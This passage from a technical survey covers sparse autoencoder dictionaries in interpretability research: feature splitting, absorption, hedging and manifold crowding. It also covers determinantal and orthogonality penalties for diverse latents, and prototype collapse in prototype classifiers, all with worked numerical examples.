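To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier for each letter on its best latent, then on its best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. The letter L, for example, had one latent for lowercase and one for uppercase. To measure absorption, they looked at words that the linear probe classified correctly but that did not activate any of the letter's latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger ablation effect than any other and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

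Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than measured, since the test misses cases where several latents absorb a concept together or the main latent fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token.

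### Composed latents

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, as "short" implies "starts with S", but latents can also combine unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that a red square activates one latent rather than two.

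The nine-latent dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. It has three latents that involve red and none for red itself, so an auditor searching for "red" would find only partial matches. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE would need 20 latents to represent the concepts separately, but 100 to represent the combinations instead.

*Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by the average nearest-neighbour cosine. In the example with three colours and three shapes, that average would be 0 for the six separate latents if their directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the nine combinations. But absorption also raises this average, as the "short" example shows, so a high value doesn't establish that composition is the cause.

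### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has only enough latents to represent one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature also picks up part of the other. They call this hedging. The reconstruction error causes it, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption.

In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy cases, feature 1 occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on 10 percent. The features are perpendicular, and the SAE has a single latent that uses the same direction to encode and decode. If that direction is exactly feature 1, the SAE perfectly reconstructs the inputs with feature 1 alone but misses feature 2 when both occur, for an average squared error of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If the latent tilts toward feature 2, to (0.96, 0.29), the error on inputs with feature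 1 alone rises from 0 to about 0.08, but the error on inputs with both falls from 1 to about 0.45, which brings the average down to about 0.07. The mixed latent reconstructs better, so training produces it, and Chanin and colleagues found that raising the sparsity penalty did not move the minimum of the loss.

To detect hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been holding parts of missing features, those parts should move to the new latents, changing the old decoder directions accordingly. The old directions changed this way at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, most strongly at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

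Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption, but their inner group, the first few latents, acts as a narrow SAE and hedges more. Chanin and colleagues balanced the two effects almost perfectly in a toy model by giving the inner group a quarter of the usual weight, though they showed that a single weight cannot always do this for every feature.

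An SAE may also merge features that it has room to represent separately. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this pays for a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Suppose *k* children are active at once and each has a component of size α that the rest of the family doesn't share. Separate latents cost λ each, for a total of *k*λ. A single latent for the whole family costs λ plus a reconstruction error of *k*α². The shared latent is cheaper when

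$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. With only one child active, the shared latent is never the better option. Zhang also calls this absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

Allowing too few latents to fire at once has a similar effect to having too few latents. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five features, two of which are active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution, but its L0 of 1.8 was slightly too low, and training added a component of the first feature to the latents for the other four. This spread one concept to four extra latents. When the first feature tended to occur without the others, the same four latents gained a negative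 component of it instead.

In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary built from the true features had a squared error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher who compared the two on reconstruction would have rejected the correct one.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, *Sparse but Wrong* estimates that the best L0 is around 200 and finds that many open SAEs are below 100. The absorption study had found a lower optimum on Gemma-2-2B, where first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Both may be right, since they tested different SAEs and concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* also reports signs that an L0 limit of 750 was too loose for some latents and too strict for others. If so, no single L0 would prevent mixing throughout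 the dictionary.

### How common features can use up the dictionary

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction. The days of the week, for example, seem to form a circle in GPT-2's activations. A feature that varies in several dimensions like this is called a feature manifold. An SAE can describe a circle roughly with a few latents or more finely with many, each firing on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues ask what happens if an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents to a manifold while rarer features have none.

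Their model treats training as a decision about how to divide *N* latents among the features. Feature *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ* and receives *nᵢ* latents. If each latent serves only one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) is the loss on feature *i* when it has *nᵢ* latents. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the first latent removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing. The best choice is then one latent for each of the *N* most common features, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found.

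For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls gradually, as *n*^−β, and that the frequency of the features falls with their rank, as *i*^−(1+α). A large β means that extra latents on the same feature soon stop helping. A large α means that rare features are much rarer than common ones. At the best allocation, moving one latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, which gives

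$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is greater than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to *N*. If β is less than α, the number of features found, *D*, grows more slowly:

$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. Ten times as many latents then capture about 6.3 times as many features, and a hundred times as many latents capture about 40 times as many. The most common feature alone would take up more than a fifth of the dictionary.

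A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple directions. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Since the simple features take one latent each, about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β for a real model. They suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They also note that splitting and absorption distort firing frequencies, so this estimate is weak evidence in any case. A second, more speculative estimate, based on how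 quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

Michaud and colleagues estimated β by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough for manifolds to use up a dictionary under either estimate of α. But every point on these surfaces has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, as it probably does in real models, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds do not use up real dictionaries. The shortage of extremely high cosine similarities between latents in Gemma Scope is consistent with that conclusion, since latents packed along a manifold would be nearly parallel.

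Shi and colleagues describe a case of crowding in a real model, in which Braun and colleagues (2024) found 593 latents assigned to a single direction. The direction had the highest variance of any at that site, but changing it had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. Training on reconstruction error rewards an SAE for explaining whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output gave the same direction two latents.

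### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested how much new information a larger SAE captures by adding its latents to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an added latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it probably supplies missing information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE probably represents that information already, so the stitched SAE adds it twice.

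Bussmann and Leask give the counts for two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

| Latents in the larger SAE | Lowered the error when added | Raised the error when added |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

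One novel latent fired on "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a cosine of 0.35, fired on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent. So doubling this dictionary added concepts, but more than half of the larger SAE's latents were versions of ones the smaller SAE already had. The threshold is only a rough guide, since about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

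Bussmann and Leask also built a combined dictionary by going through SAEs of increasing size and adding only the novel latents at each step. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the combined dictionary has an advantage in this comparison, because combined dictionaries activate many more latents per input. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

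Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, as "red square" would be to "red" and "square". To break such latents down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. The meta-latents for rugby included ones for sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland.

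Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the meta-latents miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. An auditor could use them to see which latents have a component in common, but not to conclude that those latents are interchangeable.

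Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### When splitting is the best solution

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that more data or a better optimiser would not fix splitting and absorption in dictionaries with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active, unless the two have the same direction. Since every labrador is a dog, an optimal dictionary cannot have one latent that fires on every dog and another, with a different direction, that fires only on labradors.

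Suppose a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent both fire at strength 1 on a labrador, and their directions are perpendicular. Lowering the "dog" latent to 0.9 on labradors and tilting the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" to make up the difference keeps the reconstruction exact. The "labrador" latent now has to fire at √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so the total activation falls from 2 to 1.905, and the sparsity penalty falls with it. The "dog" latent can always be lowered this way without going below zero, because it is on whenever "labrador" is. Each further step also lowers the penalty, until the "dog" latent no longer fires on labradors and absorption is complete. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed also avoids having two latents fire on the same dog, because the breeds are mutually exclusive. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent comes to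 mean "any other dog".

The theory also implies that if "labrador" has no latent of its own, an optimal dictionary must hedge between the general concept and the specific one. It mixes some of the labrador direction into its "dog" latent, however different the two directions are.

Separate latents for two concepts can be stable when the concepts are unrelated. If red things can be square or not, and square things can be red or not, each latent varies over its full range while the other is off. Stability here means only that no small change improves the dictionary. If there are spare latents, using one for red squares still lowers the penalty, by the same arithmetic as in the "short" example. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, having one for every data point is an optimal solution. Fewer can be enough, since points on the same ray from the dictionary's offset can share a latent. For data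 along a single line, two latents are always enough.

This seems to conflict with the finding that SAEs stopped adding latents to a manifold once strength varied, because a disc contains infinitely many rays. The encoder probably explains the difference. Dorrell's theory lets latents follow any pattern of activity, whereas a standard SAE computes each latent from one dot product and a threshold. Suppose a latent fires when an activation extends more than 0.9 along its direction. On a circle of radius 1, it fires only for points within about 26 degrees of that direction. But a point at radius 2 and 60 degrees away extends 1.0 along it, so the latent fires there too. A standard encoder cannot isolate a narrow ray when strengths vary this much, which may limit how far real SAEs split a concept.

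Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On web text like the SAE's training data, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 of its more active latents violated the condition. This is consistent with splitting and absorption being optimal on that text, but the condition is necessary, not sufficient, and the proof does not cover TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent that fired on French loan words in English text fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. An auditor who applies a dictionary to text unlike its training data may therefore find latents that overlap in ways they did not during training.

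## How does a determinantal objective reward variety?

An SAE's training loss does not reward distinct concepts, so researchers can add a term that rewards differences between dictionary entries, or choose a varied subset of the entries after training. Determinantal methods can do either. They use the determinant of a matrix of similarities between entries. This determinant falls towards zero as the entries become more alike.

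The determinantal objective comes from the determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution over subsets that favours sets whose members are unlike one another. Physicists introduced it to describe fermions, which behave as if they repel each other. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) uses it to summarise news articles by choosing sentences that are informative but not repetitive.

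The most common form is the L-ensemble. It starts from a table *L*, called the kernel, in which the entry *L*ᵢⱼ measures how similar items *i* and *j* are. The probability of drawing exactly the subset *Y* is

$$P(Y)=\frac{\det(L_Y)}{\det(L+I)}$$

where *L_Y* keeps only the rows and columns for the items in *Y*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The denominator equals the sum of det(*L_Y*) over all possible subsets, so the probabilities add up to 1. The kernel must be positive semidefinite, which ensures that no probability is negative. A table of dot products always meets this condition.

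With dot products as the kernel, det(*L_Y*) is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the vectors in *Y*. For two unit vectors with cosine *c*, this equals 1 − *c*², which is 0.99 when *c* is 0.1 and 0.0975 when *c* is 0.95. If these two vectors are the only items, the DPP's normalizing constants are 3.99 and 3.0975, so it draws both vectors together with probability 0.25 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

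The determinant can also detect redundancy that no pair of entries reveals. For three unit vectors it is

$$1+2c_{12}c_{13}c_{23}-c_{12}^2-c_{13}^2-c_{23}^2$$

If the latents for "red" and "square" are perpendicular and a third latent, for "red square", points halfway between them, the cosines are 0, 0.71 and 0.71, so the determinant is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Deduplication at a cosine threshold of 0.9 would keep all three latents, although the third is a combination of the other two. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) criticises pairwise measures for missing this kind of redundancy.

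### Quality and what variety costs

Most applications also give each item a quality score *q*, such as how informative a sentence is. Kulesza and Taskar multiply each unit vector by its score, which gives

$$\det(L_Y)=\Big(\prod_{i\in Y}q_i^2\Big)\det(S_Y)$$

where *S* is the table of cosines. The first factor rewards good items and the second rewards unlike ones.

Diversity can outweigh quality in this score. Two items of quality 1 with a cosine of 0.9 score 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. One of them paired with an unrelated item of quality 0.5 scores 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so the DPP favours the weaker item. In general, an unrelated item replaces a similar item of quality 1 if its squared quality exceeds 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine between the two similar items. The quality threshold is about 0.44 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. If quality measures how well a latent's explanation predicts its firing,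 a nearly meaningless latent could displace a good one. If it measures how often a latent fires, the score penalises the rare concepts that an auditor may need most.

Chen and colleagues make the balance adjustable with a weight θ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta\sum_{i\in Y}q_i+(1-\theta)\log\det(S_Y)$$

In the example above, θ would have to exceed 0.77 for the objective to favour the two similar items. *D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) varied the balance between quality and variety in a system that writes several texts in parallel and uses a DPP to decide which drafts to keep. Increasing the weight on variety at first made the texts less alike with no loss of quality, but past a certain point quality fell sharply. The system had an independent measure of text quality that could be used to find that point, whereas an auditor without a complete list of the model's features has no equivalent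 measure.

### Choosing a subset after training

Finding the subset with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large sets. Researchers usually add one item at a time instead, choosing the item that raises the log-determinant most. The gain from adding item *i* is

$$\log\det(L_{Y\cup\{i\}})-\log\det(L_Y)=\log r_i^2$$

where *rᵢ* is the length of the part of item *i* that the chosen items cannot reproduce. The algorithm first selects the longest vector. It then subtracts from every other vector the component along the selected one, selects the longest remainder, and repeats.

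The earlier dictionary P has three perpendicular latents and a fourth at (0.96, 0.28, 0), which nearly copies (1, 0, 0). Every latent starts with a squared length of 1. If the algorithm selects (1, 0, 0) first, the near-copy's remainder is (0, 0.28, 0), whose squared length is 0.08. The other two still have a squared length of 1, so the algorithm selects them next and leaves the near-copy out. In dictionary Q, the fourth latent is a real feature at (0, 0.71, 0.71). If the algorithm selects the three perpendicular latents first, the fourth has no remainder and gets the same score as an exact copy.

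The procedure can select *N* of *M* items in time proportional to *N*²*M*, as Chen and colleagues showed. Choosing 1,000 of 65,000 latents therefore takes on the order of 65 billion basic operations, which one graphics processor can do in seconds. However, the procedure has only a weak guarantee of coming close to the best subset. *Feasible Recourse Plan via Diverse Interpolation* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2023) uses a DPP to choose varied examples of successful applicants to show someone refused a loan. To compensate for the weak guarantee, it adds a second stage that swaps chosen items for unchosen ones if this improves the result.

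Selection can shorten the list that an auditor reads, but it cannot add a concept that the dictionary lacks, and it discards whatever the removed entries contributed. In *Diversity Networks*, Mariet and Sra (2015) addressed this loss when they used a DPP to shrink image classifiers. After selecting a varied set of neurons, they adjusted the remaining connections to reproduce the removed neurons' contributions as closely as possible. Networks pruned with the DPP made fewer errors than randomly pruned ones, but the adjustment greatly improved both, so much of the benefit did not depend on variety.

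Even the best subset under a determinant may not be the one with the best coverage. Iyer, Pham and Majee (2026), in *Understanding Submodular Information Measure Based Objectives for Representation Learning*, show that the log-determinant measures how widely a set spreads, whereas another function, facility location, measures how well it represents a larger set *V*:

$$f(Y)=\sum_{i\in V}\max_{j\in Y}s_{ij}$$

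Audit coverage is a version of this function in which *V* is the list of relevant concepts and each concept counts only if its best score passes a threshold. Suppose *V* contains two concepts with a cosine of 0.6, and the candidates are one accurate latent for each concept and a noise latent perpendicular to both. The two accurate latents have a determinant of 0.64, while either one paired with the noise latent has a determinant of 1, so maximizing the determinant selects the noise latent. Facility location selects the accurate pair, which scores 2, over either pair containing the noise latent, which scores 1.6. But facility location requires a list *V*, and if researchers use a sample of ordinary activations instead, common concepts dominate the sum.

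### Training with a determinant

Researchers can also change the entries themselves by adding the log-determinant to the training objective. Gradient descent then moves similar vectors apart, while the rest of the objective keeps them useful.

In *GDPP*, Elfeki, Couprie and colleagues (2019) tried to stop image generators from producing only a few kinds of output. They argued that maximising variety alone would give outputs that were far apart but unrepresentative, so they trained the generator to match the variety of real data. To do this, they compared the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a kernel for generated data with those of a kernel for real data. On artificial data with ten clusters in 1,200 dimensions, an ordinary generator covered 1.6 clusters on average and theirs covered 7.4. An SAE has no equivalent target, because nobody knows how varied the model's true features are.

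Another variant replaces the log-determinant with the average size of the subsets that the DPP would draw. Chen, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, used it to train agents to learn distinct skills. If the kernel has eigenvalues λ, the average size is

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+1}$$

For two unit vectors, this is 1 if they are perpendicular, 0.71 if their cosine similarity is 0.95, and 0.67 if they are identical. Unlike the log-determinant, it stays finite for exact copies. More recent uses include *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which rewards a language model for giving varied answers, and Pantypes, a classifier that uses a volume term to spread its prototypes apart.

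### The link to orthogonality penalties

An orthogonality penalty usually adds up the squared cosines between entries. When the entries are almost perpendicular, this is nearly the same as using a determinant. Write the table of cosines as *S* = *I* + *C*, where *C* has zeros on its diagonal. The logarithm then expands as

$$\log\det(I+C)=\mathrm{tr}(C)-\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(C^2)+\tfrac13\mathrm{tr}(C^3)-\dots$$

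where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is zero, and tr(*C*²) counts each squared cosine twice, so

$$\log\det(S)\approx-\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}^2$$

Lys and colleagues derive the matching result for the determinant itself. For three vectors whose pairwise cosines are all 0.1, the log-determinant is −0.028 and the approximation gives −0.030. At a cosine of 0.5, the values are −0.69 and −0.75. At 0.9, they are −3.58 and −2.43, so the approximation no longer holds.

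The expansion is reliable only if every eigenvalue of *C* is between −1 and 1. For random directions, this holds until the number of latents reaches about 17 percent of the number of dimensions, or about 400 in 2,304 dimensions. SAEs have far more latents than that, so results for one kind of penalty may not apply to the other.

The two penalties differ most on near-copies. For two unit vectors, what matters is how quickly each score improves as the angle between them widens:

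| Cosine | Log-determinant (gain per radian) | Squared-cosine penalty (gain per radian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.999 | 45 | 0.09 |

A squared-cosine penalty hardly separates vectors that are already almost identical, while a log-determinant separates them most strongly.

The order reverses when many latents share a moderate overlap. In the earlier absorption example, 50 word latents all contained the direction for "starts with S", so each pair had a cosine of 0.5. Their log-determinant is −30.7, about 13 times that of a single pair with a cosine of 0.95. The squared-cosine penalty counts the shared direction once for each of the 1,225 pairs and reaches 306, about 340 times its value for the single pair. A penalty of this kind, such as the one in OrtSAE (an SAE trained to keep its latents apart), may therefore affect absorption more than copying.

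### When there are more entries than dimensions

The determinant of the table of dot products is zero whenever a dictionary has more entries than dimensions, no matter how many of the entries are duplicates. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* that orthogonality penalties also become problematic when a layer has more neurons than dimensions, because the neurons cannot all be perpendicular.

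A common repair is to add a ridge, a small number ε, to the diagonal of the table. Mariet and Sra used 0.01. This makes the determinant positive, but it does not make duplicates visible. If the rows of *D* are the *n* entries, then

$$\log\det(DD^{\top}+\varepsilon I_n)=(n-d)\log\varepsilon+\log\det(D^{\top}D+\varepsilon I_d)$$

The first term is the same for every dictionary of that size. The second depends only on *D*ᵀ*D*, which measures how far the whole dictionary extends in each direction, not how individual entries compare with each other.

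Two dictionaries in the plane illustrate the consequence. One contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) twice each. The other has four directions along evenly spaced lines, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

| Measure | Two directions, each copied | Four evenly spaced lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared cosines over pairs | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2 |
| Log-determinant with a ridge of 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Log-determinant with a ridge of 0.01 | −7.81 | −7.81 |
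| Average size of a DPP draw | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Sum of absolute cosines over pairs | 2 | 2.83 |
| Largest absolute cosine | 1 | 0.71 |

The first five measures are the same for both dictionaries, even though every entry in the first has an exact copy. These measures depend only on the eigenvalues of the table of dot products, which are 2, 2, 0 and 0 for both. The largest cosine distinguishes the two. The sum of absolute cosines also differs, but it is lower for the dictionary of copies, which makes that dictionary look better.

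The same happens in any number of dimensions. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) gives the lowest possible total of squared cosines for *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions, counting every ordered pair and each vector with itself. When *n* is at least *d*, the minimum is *n*²/*d*, and a set reaches it exactly when it is a tight frame, meaning that it extends equally in every direction. Repeating a set of *d* perpendicular vectors any number of times gives a tight frame. An SAE with 64,512 latents in 2,304 dimensions could therefore have the best possible score with 28 copies of each of 2,304 perpendicular directions. Counting each pair of different latents once, its squared cosines would total about 871,000. Random directions would score slightly worse, at about 903,000, even though almost none would be near-copies.

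Better optimisation would not help, because this penalty has the same value for a tight frame full of copies as for one without any. Training can reach the minimum, since the theorem in the title of Mixon and colleagues' chapter establishes that the penalty has no local minima other than its global ones. *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (Ambrus, 2014) proves this for real vectors. At the minimum, only the reconstruction and sparsity terms still affect the directions, and these terms cause splitting and absorption.

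A penalty that sums a power of the absolute cosine over all pairs of vectors can reward or discourage copies, depending on the power. Three unit vectors in the plane can be two perpendicular directions with one repeated, or three evenly spaced lines with absolute cosines of 0.5. With a power of 1, the arrangement with the copy scores 1 and the evenly spaced one scores 1.5, so the copy gives the lower penalty. With squared cosines the scores are 1 and 0.75, and with fourth powers they are 1 and 0.19. *The minimizers of the p-frame potential* (2019) solves the general case of one more vector than there are dimensions. For powers below about 1.58, the lowest-scoring arrangement is always a perpendicular set with one exact repeat. The plain absolute cosine is therefore a poor penalty for preventing duplicates in a large dictionary.

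### Other kernels and their cost

A nonlinear kernel removes the limit set by the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel

$$K(u,v)=\exp(-\varepsilon^2\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$$

where ε now sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Its determinant is positive for any number of vectors as long as no two are identical. With ε = 1, it is 0 for the dictionary of copies in the plane and 0.28 for the evenly spaced one.

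Researchers then have to choose ε, which has much the same effect as choosing a deduplication threshold. At ε = 1, two directions with a cosine of 0.9 have a similarity of 0.82, so the determinant treats them as near-duplicates. At ε = 3, their similarity is only 0.17. If the two directions represent praise and flattery, the objective pushes them apart strongly at ε = 1 but only weakly at ε = 3.

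Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers with this determinant applied to the neurons' weights. On handwritten digits, it lowered the error rate from 2.14 to 1.64 percent, while an orthogonality penalty lowered it to 1.95 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the determinant lowered the error rate from 32.95 to 32.16 percent, the orthogonality penalty to 32.65, and an objective that separated only the closest pair to 32.06. These results show that the nonlinear version is practical and can improve accuracy, but not whether the neurons came to represent more concepts.

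Chen and colleagues point out that vectors pointing in opposite directions have a determinant of zero, just as identical ones do. They suggest using (1 + *c*)/2 as the similarity, which makes opposites maximally different. Liu and colleagues instead treat opposites as redundant. They add an imaginary opposite for every neuron, so that training also separates neurons lying along the same line. The first approach seems safer for SAEs, because the two ends of one axis can need separate latents.

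The kernel can also compare entries by when they fire. Mariet and Sra described each neuron by its activations over the training data and found that a Gaussian kernel worked much better than a linear one. Under such a kernel, the two French latents discussed earlier would count as unrelated because they fired on different tokens, even though they had the same decoder direction. This suits an auditor who reads lists of active latents, but one who steers the model needs a kernel based on decoder directions.

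Mariet and Sra's exact recipe would make rare latents look like duplicates because they almost never fire. They set the similarity to exp(−β × squared distance), where β is 10 divided by the number of inputs. Over a million tokens, two latents that each fire once at strength 1, on different tokens, have a squared distance of 2 and a similarity of 0.99998. Two latents that each fire at that strength on 10,000 tokens, with no overlap, have a similarity of 0.82. A DPP would therefore tend to drop one of the two rare latents. Scaling every latent's activation vector to the same length first would avoid this.

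A third option is to convert the written explanations into vectors and compare those. This comes closest to what an auditor reads, but two latents with the same vague explanation would count as duplicates even if they represent different things. With a linear kernel, the earlier limit also applies, now set by the number of dimensions in the text vectors.

These kernels require a lot of computation during training. Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025), in *Keep your distance*, note that pairwise objectives take time proportional to at least the square of the number of vectors, and determinants take time proportional to the cube. For 65,536 latents, the table of similarities alone needs 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the determinant takes about 280 trillion operations per training step. The linear kernel with a ridge needs far less computation, because the identity above reduces it to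 a 2,304 by 2,304 table, but it cannot detect copies. Penalising only the similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour targets duplicates with less computation. It still requires comparing all pairs to find the neighbours, but it avoids the determinant.

Researchers could also compute the log-determinant on a random sample of fewer latents than there are dimensions. This distinguishes the two dictionaries in the plane even with the linear kernel. The average log-determinant over all pairs is −0.46 for the evenly spaced lines and minus infinity for the copies. But if each training step sampled 2,000 of 65,536 latents, both members of a given duplicate pair would appear in the sample only about once in 1,070 steps.

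## Why do prototypes collapse, and what happened when they were pushed apart?

Prototype classifiers are a useful test case for diversity objectives because they use their prototypes to make decisions, so pushing the prototypes apart can change the model's accuracy as well as its explanations. In prototype collapse, several prototypes move to nearly the same point. The explanation for a bird's predicted species might then compare its wing with five almost identical wings.

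Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, reported an early case in ProSeNet, which classifies sequences such as restaurant reviews and proteins by comparing them with learned examples. When ProSeNet had more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes, training often produced similar or duplicate prototypes. Ming and colleagues added a penalty for every pair of prototypes closer than a chosen distance:

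$$R_d=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;d_{min}-\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert\big)^2$$

With a minimum distance of 1, the penalty is 0.36 for a pair of prototypes 0.4 apart and zero for a pair 1.5 apart. It pushes hardest on the closest pairs, unlike a squared-cosine penalty. Without the penalty, a model with 100 prototypes for reviews had many near-duplicates, which gave similar scores to the same test reviews. Adding it made the scores vary much more between prototypes. It also improved accuracy on proteins for every number of prototypes tested, and on reviews when there were many prototypes. *ProtoPointNet* (2026), a classifier for 3D dental scans, uses almost the same penalty within each class.

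### Why two prototypes stay together

Gradient descent moves each prototype in the direction that lowers the loss. If two prototypes sit at the same point and count equally, that direction is the same for both, so they stay together.

What happens after a small nudge depends on the loss. Cirrincione (2026), in *DDCL*, studies this for clustering, where each data point *z* belongs partly to every prototype. Prototype *j* has the share

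$$q_j=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2/T)}{\sum_l\exp(-\lVert z-p_l\rVert^2/T)}$$

where a higher temperature *T* makes the shares more equal. Cirrincione compares a mixture loss, which measures how far the weighted average of the prototypes is from the point, with a distance loss, which measures how far each prototype is from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mix}=\Big\lVert z-\sum_j q_jp_j\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{dist}=\sum_j q_j\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

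*DDCL* concludes that collapse is stable under the mixture loss and unstable under the distance loss. The proof for the distance loss appears to contain a sign error. The proof places two prototypes a small distance ε on either side of a shared point and derives a separating force of 2ε(*q*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ). But the loss rises in that direction, so training moves the prototypes the opposite way. As long as the shares stay fixed, both prototypes move towards the data point and the gap between them shrinks.

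The experiments nevertheless support the conclusion. Cirrincione trained two prototypes on 300 points arranged in two crescents, with ten runs at each of three temperatures. The prototypes never collapsed under the distance loss, but under the mixture loss they collapsed in every run at the highest temperature.

A likely reason is that the shares change as the prototypes move. Suppose there are data points at −1 and 1, and prototypes at −0.1 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the right-hand prototype has a share of 0.69 in the right-hand point and 0.31 in the left-hand one. The weighted average is 0.38, so the distance loss moves the prototype outwards from 0.1 towards 0.38. At a temperature of 4, the shares are 0.525 and 0.475 and the average is 0.05, so the prototype moves towards the other prototype. When the prototypes are close together, they separate only if the temperature is below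 2, which is twice the variance of the data.

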